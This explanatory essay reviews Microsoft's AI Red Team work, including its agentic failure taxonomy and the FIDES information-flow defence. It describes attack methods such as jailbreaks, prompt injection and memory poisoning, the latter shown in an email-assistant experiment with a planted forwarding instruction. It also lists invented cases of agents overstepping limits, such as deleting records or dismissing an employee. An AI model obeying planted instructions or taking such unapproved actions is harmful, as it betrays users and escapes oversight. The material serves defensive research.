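Most AI safety research assumes that someone is trying to misuse the system, but the AI Red Team also tests what happens when people use it normally. The team argues that a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone tricks the model into giving it.

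In one case study, testers played distressed users in long conversations with a chatbot. The users they played had lost a loved one, asked for mental health advice, or said they intended to harm themselves. The team doesn't report how the chatbot replied. It was still working with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. The guidelines would describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm to the user.

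Another case study looked for gender bias in an image generator. The testers wrote prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. If the generator were equally likely to draw the boss as a man or a woman, 50 pictures would contain between 18 and 32 female bosses about 97% of the time, so a count well outside that range would be good evidence of a skew. The team published four sample pictures but no counts.

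Even with the counts, someone would have to decide whether the right result is an even split, a match with the real workforce, or something else. The team says responsible AI harms are harder to assess than security flaws for this reason and two others. Testers who find a harmful reply often don't know how likely the same prompt is to produce it again, and they can't explain why the model gave it. By contrast, testers can usually reproduce a security flaw such as the one in FFmpeg by repeating the steps, and engineers can see its cause in the code.

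### What automation leaves to people

Automation helps testers estimate how likely a failure is, because software can send the same prompt many times and count the failures. The team says PyRIT moved its operations from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. PyRIT can also use versions of powerful models without safety restrictions to attack other models, so testers, like attackers, benefit when AI improves.

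The team gives three reasons why red teaming still needs people, the first of which is expertise. Language models work well as judges for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but the team has needed specialists to assess replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

Language and culture are another reason. The team reports that the Phi-3.5 models kept their safety behaviour "surprisingly well" in the other languages it tested, though Microsoft had done the safety training only in English. That result doesn't extend to every language, since Phi-3.5-mini refused less often in Japanese. The team says that languages with less training text need more study, and that some harms need to be defined differently in other cultures.

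Finally, people can judge how a reply would feel to the person reading it, which matters most in conversations like those with the distressed user.

The team supports these points with examples from its own work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) provides more systematic evidence that people shape even automated tests. The study reviewed 228 manual and automated exercises and found that their instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length and how precisely they named the risks. It then simulated exercises with AI agents as testers. Changing the instructions strongly affected which attacks the agents tried and which harms they found, so anyone reading the results of an automated exercise also needs to see its instructions.

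### The strain on testers

Testers looking for harmful content have to read it, and often have to get a model to write it. The AI Red Team acknowledges that its members may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. It says red teams need procedures that let people step away and resources to support their mental health, but it doesn't describe its own in any detail.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, compare red teaming with content moderation, in which people review what others post online. They want computer scientists and social scientists to study red teaming together, including the conditions of the people who do it, so that the industry doesn't repeat its recent mistakes. They used no internal information from Microsoft, so their essay isn't evidence about how the AI Red Team treats its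 staff.

According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), red teaming carries some of the same mental health risks as content moderation and adds others. Moderators review existing material, while red teamers create it with the model, often by playing a role, then record how harmful it was and start again. In the AI Red Team's test with the distressed user, for example, someone had to write as a person who intended to harm themselves.

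Siva Kumar also co-wrote a paper on the human side of the work with colleagues from Microsoft Research, OpenAI and several universities (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*). Better software could reduce the strain somewhat, since a model judge can screen obvious hate speech before anyone reads it, but it would help less with the cases that most need human judgement.

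### When success rates can be compared

Microsoft's AI Red Team claims that red teaming is different from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of marking the answers, which makes models easy to compare but covers only the harms its writers had in mind. Red teaming takes more human effort, but it can find harms that nobody has defined yet or that matter only in one product.

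In the team's example, testers examined whether a leading language model could help automate scams. They got the model to accept the role of a scammer and connected it to speech software so it could talk with a victim. A benchmark of written questions wouldn't have tested that combination. The test showed that someone could build such a system, but not how many people it would fool, because the team reports no trial with real listeners.

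A red team that uses PyRIT to send thousands of prompts and report a success rate is much closer to benchmarking. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when such rates can be compared. All six work at Microsoft, four of them at Microsoft Research. Their criticism applies to using success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is more effective. They don't object to red teaming that only aims to produce examples of failure.

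Two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, and a rate counted by attempt doesn't measure the same thing as one counted by goal. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time on every request. One tester tries it once per request and can expect a rate of about 1%. Another tries it 100 times per request, counts any success, and can expect a rate of

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Both measured the same attack on the same model correctly, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the second attack was far stronger.

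Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B. The first, which uses gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request, had a 31% success rate. The second, which varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words, had an 89% success rate. But the comparison used one reply per request for the first method and the best of 392 for the second. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

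They also measured the effect of repetition alone. An earlier study had sent Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful requests once each, without a jailbreak, and 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, with the model set to vary its output widely, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study succeeded on 88% of the requests, also counting any success among about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an elaborate jailbreak may do little better than repeating the request.

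Microsoft's own Crescendo study has the same fault. It compares Crescendo with Chain of Attack, but only Crescendo got ten runs per task.

Counting results the same way isn't enough if the test measures the wrong thing. The 160 requests included ten about political activities that OpenAI supposedly forbade. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model can therefore get a worse safety score for answering questions that the policy allows.

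Judges cause a further problem, because they can make different errors on different models. Suppose two models each give harmful replies to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both:

| Model | Harmful replies the judge catches | Harmless replies it wrongly flags | Reported success rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% | 50% |

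Model B looks much less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge. This happens in practice. Researchers in another study noticed that their judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, an error they rarely saw with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what counts as success before testing, checking that the requests are harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. A red team has to do all of this to compare products, but to report a broken product to its engineers, it only has to show them the failure.

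### What a clean result shows

Sometimes a red team finds nothing, and a company may want to cite that as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. If a model gives harmful replies to a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts all miss the problem is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a set of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench list, the chances are:

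| True rate of harmful replies | Chance that 520 prompts find none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence that fewer than 1 in 100 prompts get a harmful reply, but it would probably look the same even if the model had a failure that happens once in 10,000 prompts. It would take about 30,000 prompts to bring the chance of missing that rarer failure below 5%. Real test sets also provide less evidence than their size suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on one another. If the prompts came in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts would provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones.

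Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because an unsafe model would survive 10% of such campaigns and a safe one 90%. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe model gave harmful replies to 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one to half as many.

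But a campaign that would break both models 90% of the time provides no evidence about which one the testers have. Kaur therefore considers attack success rate the wrong measure of a test's value. A jailbreak that works on nearly everything, as Crescendo did when Microsoft's researchers ran it by hand in 2024, can show that models are vulnerable but does little to distinguish safer models from less safe ones.

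Kaur also warns against counting each message in a campaign as a separate test. If testers choose each message based on the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial. To interpret a failed campaign, they need to know how often it would succeed against a model known to have the weakness, so they should try it on one. The AI Red Team reports no such control in its paper. Outsiders therefore couldn't quantify how strongly a clean result from one of its operations suggests that a weakness is absent, although the team doesn't ask them to, since its lessons rest on weaknesses it found. A reproducible model failure needs less interpretation because it proves that the model can produce the harmful output.

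The figures for skilled campaigns are illustrative, and Kaur assumed the rates for harmful replies because companies publish few real ones. The calculations are still a good check on any company that reports zero failures without saying how many independent tests it ran.

### Vague tests and late tests

Other critics question how companies organise red teaming and what they do with the results. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what testers should report. Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The researchers say that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning a show of protection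 that does little to protect anyone.

They relied on public information and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also found that in all six cases red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had missed. They object to treating an open-ended search for problems as a certificate of safety, and the AI Red Team agrees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, but warns that limited access and transparency often weaken it and other ways of checking AI systems.

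The AI Red Team's ontology partly addresses the complaint about vagueness by making testers state which system they attacked, whom they imitated and what went wrong. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to include the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. The ontology's five fields don't cover these, although the team's diagram of it links weaknesses to mitigations.

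The paper doesn't report whether any of the AI Red Team's 80 operations delayed or stopped a product. The team's job is to find risks and pass them on. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize most testing for concentrating on flaws in the model and neglecting the people and systems around it. They cite the AI Red Team's paper in support because it also recommends attacking whole products. But they want red teams involved from the first proposal for a system until its retirement. At the proposal stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Microsoft's eight lessons mostly apply once there is a product to attack, though its later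 Clarity tool prompts developers to consider some of these questions before they write any code.

Satisfying both sets of critics would be hard. Feffer and colleagues want a narrower, better-defined activity that outsiders can judge, whereas Majumdar and colleagues would extend red teaming to every stage of a project and to legal and management staff. The wider version might prevent more mistakes, but a company could also claim to have done it after a few meetings. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their plan would require organisational changes and new tools, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems whose output varies from run to run.

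## April 2025: a list of the ways AI agents fail

In April 2025, three months after publishing its eight lessons, Microsoft's AI Red Team released *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), which describes 27 ways AI agents can fail. The team presented the list as a continuation of its 2019 catalogue.

### What agents add to a chatbot

A chatbot can mislead or upset the person reading its replies, but an agent can also act on its mistakes by itself. If a chatbot misjudges an email, the user gets a bad summary, whereas an agent with email tools may answer, delete or forward the message. Some agents start work in response to events such as security alerts, so nobody may be watching when they go wrong.

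An instruction that an attacker plants in an ordinary chat usually disappears when the conversation ends. If an agent saves it to memory, the instruction can come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker never sees.

When several agents work together, each one reads the others' messages and has the same trouble telling instructions from data that a model has with outside email. Agents may also have different permissions, so an attacker who controls one agent can try to get another with more permissions to act for them.

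### How the team compiled the list

The red team interviewed outside developers of agents and consulted groups across Microsoft, including Microsoft Research and MSRC. It also tried to make existing agents fail, reviewed code and read research on agents not yet deployed. The list therefore mixes failures the testers had seen with failures they expected, without marking which are which. Microsoft later called this first version "largely forward-looking".

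Bryan and colleagues sort the failures along two axes. A security failure costs the system its confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure harms users or society. Each failure is also either new, meaning that it occurs only in agents, or existing, meaning that other AI systems have it but agents make it more likely or more damaging. Microsoft (2025) gave bias and hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact, as examples of existing failures. These are the main entries, with examples adapted from the paper:

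| Kind | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New, security | Agent compromise | A jailbreak makes an agent refuse every later user's requests |
| New, security | Agent injection | An intruder adds ten agents that all vote the same way to a system that decides by consensus |
| New, security | Agent impersonation | A fake agent takes the real security agent's name and receives its work |
| New, security | Multi-agent jailbreak | Agents assemble a jailbreak between them, so a filter on the user's message misses it |
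| New, safety | Prioritisation leading to user safety issues | A database agent runs short of space and deletes old records to make room for new ones |
| New, safety | Harms of allocation | A scheduling agent favours US staff and gives colleagues elsewhere the awkward hours |
| New, safety | Organisational knowledge loss | A firm loses access to its bookkeeping agent, and nobody left can do the accounts |
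| Existing, security | Human-in-the-loop bypass | An attacker floods a user with approval requests until the user stops reading them |
| Existing, security | Knowledge base poisoning | An employee adds praise for themselves to the files that a performance-review agent reads |
| Existing, security | Insufficient isolation | Code that an agent runs reaches a database it was never meant to touch |
| Existing, security | Excessive agency | A manager asks for advice about a weak employee, and the agent dismisses the employee |
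| Existing, safety | Consent without enough information | An agent asks permission to send an email but doesn't say to whom |
| Existing, safety | Misinterpretation of instructions | A user says "get rid of it" about one record, and the agent deletes the whole table |

All six new security failures, four of which are in the table, can occur only in systems with several agents. A single agent with tools and memory mostly has older weaknesses, with worse consequences. Bryan and colleagues call indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure, because agents read so much outside data and it can lead to other failures. They class it as existing, so a developer who read only the new entries would miss it.

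### Poisoning an email assistant's memory

The paper's one experiment tests memory poisoning, which Bryan and colleagues also class as an existing type of failure. They built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could save and look up facts, past events and procedures, and that chose for itself what to save.

The attacker's email arrived first and contained an instruction to send certain later emails to an outside address. The researchers then gave the assistant 30 ordinary emails. Ten needed a reply, ten needed only a notification to the user, and ten needed no action. The ten that needed replies were all about the company's internal code, which the attacker wanted.

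The assistant forwarded the correspondence in four cases out of ten. In the other six, it replied without checking its memory, so it never read the planted instruction. The researchers then told the assistant in its system prompt to check its memory before replying, and the attack's success rate rose to over 80%.

Four of the ten emails succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The increase is still believable because the researchers could see what caused it. The assistant now checked its memory before every reply, a change that a developer might also make to improve the product, since an assistant that ignores its memory gives worse answers.

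The poisoned assistant handled unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. In some runs it revealed the attack by mentioning the forwarding in its reply, but the researchers found that different wording made the attack much harder to notice.

Bryan and colleagues recommend that something outside the assistant authenticate or validate every change to its memory, and that the system check a retrieved memory for relevance and accuracy before acting on it. Microsoft also suggests limiting which components can access the memory and controlling the format of what they store. For example, a memory that can hold only a preferred meeting time has little room for an instruction to forward email.

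The researchers didn't report testing any of these defences, so the paper doesn't show how far they would reduce the 80%. If a person has to approve each memory, they may also get so many requests that they approve them without reading, which is the human-in-the-loop failure on the same list. A fixed rule about where internal email may go would work even if the memory were poisoned, and Microsoft's FIDES research takes that approach.

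In February 2026 Microsoft reported "numerous real‑world attempts" at memory poisoning, including through "Summarize with AI" buttons, though the aim was promotion rather than stealing email.

### What a year of testing changed

In June 2026 Microsoft's red team issued a second version of the list with seven more failure modes. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) explains that agents had spread before the security community was ready for them. An audit of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, found 512 vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.

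Two of the additions concern tools from other suppliers. The first is supply chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with a component such as a plugin or a prompt template. The component does not need to contain malicious code, because a sentence in a tool's description can be enough to change what the agent does. The second is abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. For example, a malicious server can override a trusted server's instructions.

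The revision also covers attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents can read text too small for a person to notice. Goal hijacking means redirecting an agent with instructions that look like part of its task. In session context contamination, an attacker introduces information early in a long session that biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong. The other two additions cover agents that claim permissions they don't have when dealing with other agents, and agents that disclose how they work.

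Microsoft says that a year of testing confirmed some of the 2025 predictions and disproved others, but its announcement doesn't name the ones that were wrong. Testers exploited human-in-the-loop bypass most consistently. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also common, and testers often combined them. The announcement gives no counts. All three were on the 2025 list as existing security failures. None of the six new security failures on that list appears among the main findings, possibly because agents working in teams were rarer in the products Microsoft tested.

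The testers also found that many of their most damaging attacks depended on learning how an agent was built, which they could often do by asking the agent. A leaked system prompt may therefore help an attacker begin a damaging attack, even though MSRC doesn't count the leak itself as a vulnerability.

Microsoft now advises developers to split combined actions into separate approval requests and to ask for more scrutiny when an action is hard to undo. Each request should also describe the tool calls the agent is about to make, not repeat the agent's own account of them. This addresses the case in the table where the agent asks to send an email without naming the recipient.

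### AutoJack

Two weeks after the revision, Microsoft (2026) disclosed a flaw its researchers had found in AutoGen Studio, a free program for building prototype agents with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. They called the attack AutoJack. If a developer ran AutoGen Studio and a browsing agent on the same computer, a malicious web page that the agent opened could start any program there with AutoGen Studio's permissions.

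The attack combined three weaknesses in the part of AutoGen Studio that connects to tools. This part accepted connections from the same computer on the assumption that outsiders couldn't make them, but a browsing agent can open an outsider's page on that computer. The login check skipped this part because the designers expected the part to do its own checking, but it didn't. It also had no list of permitted programs, so it ran whatever program a request named.

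The maintainers removed the ability to name a program in the connection request and made tool connections go through the login check. Microsoft reported no real attacks and said that the vulnerable code had never been in a release on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The Hacker News (2026) downloaded the packages and found the code in two pre-release versions, so Microsoft's statement was too broad. Few people were probably exposed, because an ordinary installation skips pre-release versions.

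AutoJack fits the 2025 entry on insufficient isolation fairly well. The entry's example involves code that an agent runs, while AutoJack used a page that an agent opened, but in both cases the agent could reach something it didn't need. An engineer who applied that entry to AutoGen Studio would have asked what else on the computer a browsing agent could contact. Following the 2025 advice to isolate agents from their surroundings would also have stopped the attack, and Microsoft repeated that advice after AutoJack, recommending a separate account, container or virtual machine.

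But isolation is such a broad category that almost any agent flaw could be connected to it. The engineer couldn't have learned from the list that the login check skipped the tool connections. That was an ordinary programming mistake, and so was running any program on request. The 2026 entry on MCP seems closer because the faulty code handled MCP connections, but the entry mainly concerns malicious tools and servers that give an agent instructions. In AutoJack, the model only had to open a page, which is a browsing agent's job, and the page's script carried out the rest of the attack. Microsoft acknowledges that Prompt Shields might catch a planted instruction that sends the agent to the page but can't stop the script.

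### Comparison with OWASP's list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community whose lists of common software risks are a standard reference, published its own list for agents in December 2025. According to OWASP, more than 100 experts contributed. It has ten entries, which match Microsoft's only roughly:

| OWASP's risk | Closest entries in Microsoft's 2025 list | Closest addition in 2026 |
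|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection | Goal hijacking |
| Tool misuse | Tool compromise, in part | MCP and plugin abuse |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Incorrect permissions, agent impersonation | False claims of permission between agents |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Tool compromise, in part | Supply chain compromise |
| Unexpected code execution | Insufficient isolation | None |
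| Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning, knowledge base poisoning | Session context contamination |
| Insecure communication between agents | Agent impersonation | False claims of permission between agents |
| Cascading failures | None | None |
| Exploiting people's trust in agents | Human-in-the-loop bypass | None |
| Rogue agents | Excessive agency, in part | None |

OWASP's entry on code execution describes AutoJack more directly than anything in Microsoft's list, because code execution is the result of AutoJack. OWASP also has an entry for cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through many agents and systems. Microsoft's list covers more kinds of harm to people, including unfair scheduling, emotional dependence on an agent and the loss of skills within an organisation. None of these has its own entry in OWASP's ten.

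The overlap is weak evidence that either list is complete, because the lists aren't independent. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) point out in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that Microsoft's 2025 paper refers to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents. Two members of Microsoft's red team, including Pete Bryan, also sat on the expert board that reviewed the OWASP list.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent check. It reviewed 98 sources and identified 284 distinct attacks on agents, the largest share of which targeted tools, MCP and the actions agents take. Microsoft's 2025 list had one entry on compromised tools, so the two additions in 2026 filled a gap. The review also found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular defence to a particular attack, but only 278 had been tested directly, so the untested remedies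 for memory poisoning are typical of the field.

### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

Most of Microsoft's safety entries involve no attacker, but many describe side effects of relying on agents. Four entries most directly describe an agent doing the wrong thing by itself: prioritisation leading to user safety issues, excessive agency, misinterpretation of instructions and hallucination. The database agent that deletes old records to make room for new ones resembles the cleaning robot in the 2019 catalogue that knocks over a vase.

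Bryan and colleagues briefly describe each of these failures and give one or two invented scenarios, but report no experiments on them. Some of their general advice still applies, because an agent without permission to delete records can't delete them, whether an attacker or its own reasoning led it to try.

The list treats misalignment, in which an agent pursues a purpose that neither its user nor its creator wants, as a possible effect of other failures. It can result from an attack or from problems in the training data or the model, and the paper refers readers to alignment research for more detail. The list also leaves out failures that agents inherit from their models, unless being an agent adds something new. This keeps the list manageable, but it has no entry for an agent that hides its actions from the people supervising it. A red team that planned its tests from the list could easily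 forget to look for that.

The 2026 additions mostly describe what attackers do, so they don't fill this gap. Neither version has an entry for agents that collude without having been compromised, a risk that Hayete Gallot of Microsoft Security raised in October 2026.

OWASP has one entry on the subject, rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say it covers "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", but it also includes agents compromised by an attacker. Truong-Le and colleagues excluded ordinary model errors from their review. Microsoft has studied such failures as a debugging problem, and in 2026 it released AgentRx, which includes 115 failed agent runs annotated by hand.

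Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* matches OWASP's risks with controls in Copilot Studio. One of its controls for rogue agents is a rule that an agent can't change its own logic unless someone republishes it. That rule wouldn't have protected the records in the database example, because the agent could delete them without changing its logic. Allowing the agent to add records but not delete them would have prevented the loss.

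## May 2025 to 2026: controlling what data an agent may act on

A fixed permission can stop an agent from deleting records, but it is too blunt for many jobs. An email assistant, for example, has to be able to send email, and whether it should send a particular message depends on what prompted it to and whether the recipient may see the contents. Spotlighting and Prompt Shields try to help a model or a filter detect planted instructions, but attackers can get past both. Under information-flow control, ordinary code labels each piece of data by where it came from and who may read it, then checks the labels before the agent acts, so the decision doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

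Computer scientists worked out the basic theory of information-flow control in the 1970s. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, applied it to AI agents and built a system called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System).

### Labels and how they combine

FIDES gives data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label records who may read the data, either by marking it public or secret, or by listing those people.

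When an agent produces something from several sources, the result takes the stricter label. Anything that draws on both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from June 2026, gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the sales figures yet. Once the agent has read both, whatever it writes has the readers

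{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, he would be on both lists and the reply could go.

The code can't trace which email influenced which sentence, so it treats everything the model writes as influenced by everything the model has read. This is safe but overcautious, because a reply to Marco about lunch would get the same label as one about sales.

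### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

An agent's planner chooses each step. It sends the conversation to a language model, runs whatever tool call the model returns, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. If the planner only tracked labels, the first outside email would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent could no longer use any tool that requires trust.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planner's model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, which is enough for a request such as "send my top three emails to a colleague".

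FIDES summarises the emails with a second, "quarantined" model, an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. This model receives the variable and a question but has no tools. Its answer goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted.

The planner can also require the answer to take a fixed form, such as yes or no. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice of eight at most three. A developer may decide that one bit is too little to deliver an instruction and let the planner read the answer. For example, the planner can ask whether an email contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable and passes the variable to the calendar. A hostile email could still cause an unwanted meeting, but it couldn't give the planner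 a new task.

If none of this is enough, the planner can open a variable and read it. The conversation then becomes untrusted.

Before every tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as paying money, only if the decision came from a trusted conversation.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

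A developer can require one particular rule, both rules, or either. In their tests, the researchers required payments and password changes to meet the first rule. Emails could be sent if they met either rule, but an email with an untrusted link had to meet the first.

### An email with a hidden request

Suppose Alex asks an assistant to summarise the latest email from Sam, an outsider, and send the summary to Dana, Alex's manager. Hidden text in the email asks the assistant to find a company contract and forward it to Sam. If the planner uses the quarantined model, the labels are as follows:

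| Step | Label on the new data | Conversation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex makes the request | Trusted, public | Trusted | None needed |
| The assistant fetches the email, and FIDES hides it in a variable | Untrusted, readers Alex and Sam | Trusted | Allowed, since reading has no outside effect |
| The quarantined model summarises it | Untrusted, readers Alex and Sam | Trusted | Allowed |
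| The assistant sends the summary to Dana | No new data | Trusted | Allowed, since the decision came from Alex's request |

The hidden request reaches only the quarantined model, which can't find or send files. Dana isn't on the email's list of readers, but a trusted decision can add her.

Now suppose the planner opens the email itself and its model falls for the trick:

| Step | Label on the new data | Conversation | Decision |
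|---|---|---|---|
| The planner opens the email | Untrusted, readers Alex and Sam | Untrusted, readers Alex and Sam | Allowed |
| The assistant fetches the contract, which Alex and Dana may read | Untrusted, reader Alex | Untrusted, reader Alex | Allowed, since reading has no outside effect |
| The assistant tries to send the contract to Sam | No new data | Untrusted, reader Alex | Refused |

The email fails both rules, because the decision to send it came from an untrusted conversation and Sam isn't allowed to read the contract. The contract wasn't sent, even though the assistant did everything the attacker asked. Rewording the hidden request wouldn't help Sam, whereas contestants in LLMail-Inject could keep rewording an email until it got past a filter.

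In the first version, however, Sam's text could tell the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary, and Dana would receive it, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of outside email.

### What the guarantee covers

The researchers show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two possible states of the agent's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, which are identical in everything public and may differ in what is secret. If the agent carries out the same steps *g* on both, the public results are also identical:

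if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

Here =ₗ means "the same in everything public". The proof's weak point is its assumption that the steps are the same. An agent might visit a public website only if a secret deal has closed, and an outsider who saw the visit could infer that it had. Preventing this would essentially mean banning every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything secret, which the researchers considered too restrictive. The proof also leaves out timing and message length, so FIDES wouldn't stop an eavesdropper who reconstructs replies from token lengths.

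The guarantee depends on correct labels and sensible policies. It also assumes that the user, the models, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The assumption about tool descriptions is the weakest, because Microsoft's red team added malicious tools to its list of agent failures in 2026. *PACE* (2026) also questions this assumption for deployed agents, whose planners may read descriptions that an attacker wrote. In *A2M* (2026), a defence modelled on FIDES greatly reduced the success of attacks involving third-party tools but didn't stop them all.

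### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. The tasks take place in simulations of an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack.

With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. The best probabilistic defence in the comparison, which has the model discard tools it won't need before it starts, allowed 20. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on, so it needed the policy check to stop the remaining attacks.

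AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against the full system, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. Throughout the tests, they discounted attacks whose tool call the policy blocked, attacks whose goal the policy allowed, and attacks that only changed the assistant's text, such as by making it recommend a particular place. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a similar case with another flow-control system, where the only "successful" attack was an assistant quoting hotel reviews that mentioned a rival hotel. Discounting that attack is reasonable, but a biased recommendation can harm a user, so a score of zero means only that no attack broke the policy.

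The labels were also unrealistically good, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data has to guess which fields attackers will use.

Security cost a lot of ordinary work. These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack, using OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. The last column is the simple average of the four settings:

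| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Simple planner with labels and policies | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| FIDES with policies | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 16% more tasks with o1 and 8% more with GPT-4o, but these are percentage-point gains over the simple planner under the same policies. Compared with the unprotected agent, FIDES's task completion was 23 points lower with o1 and 34 points lower with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues call this loss "modest", which understates it.

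With o1, the extra work of handling variables accounts for about 6 of the 23 points, and the policies account for the rest. Better models should reduce the part due to variables. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names, and in one task it needlessly fetched a list of Slack channels, which made the conversation untrusted.

The second part is harder to reduce because some tasks require untrusted data to decide what the agent does. For example, if a user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it, FIDES blocks the payment because reading the bill made the conversation untrusted. The code cannot distinguish a real bill from an attacker's fake one. By the researchers' count, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

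### CaMeL and other designs

Google DeepMind published a similar design, CaMeL, two months before FIDES. Its trusted model turns the user's request into a complete Python program before reading any outside data. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where data came from and checks policies before each tool call, while a quarantined model handles the untrusted text. The program can include branches, but the model can't rewrite it after seeing a result. FIDES plans one step at a time and can choose to read untrusted data, but it then loses access to some tools.

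According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls its cost "comparatively modest". Costa and colleagues didn't test FIDES against CaMeL. Microsoft's later work reports that designs of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30%.

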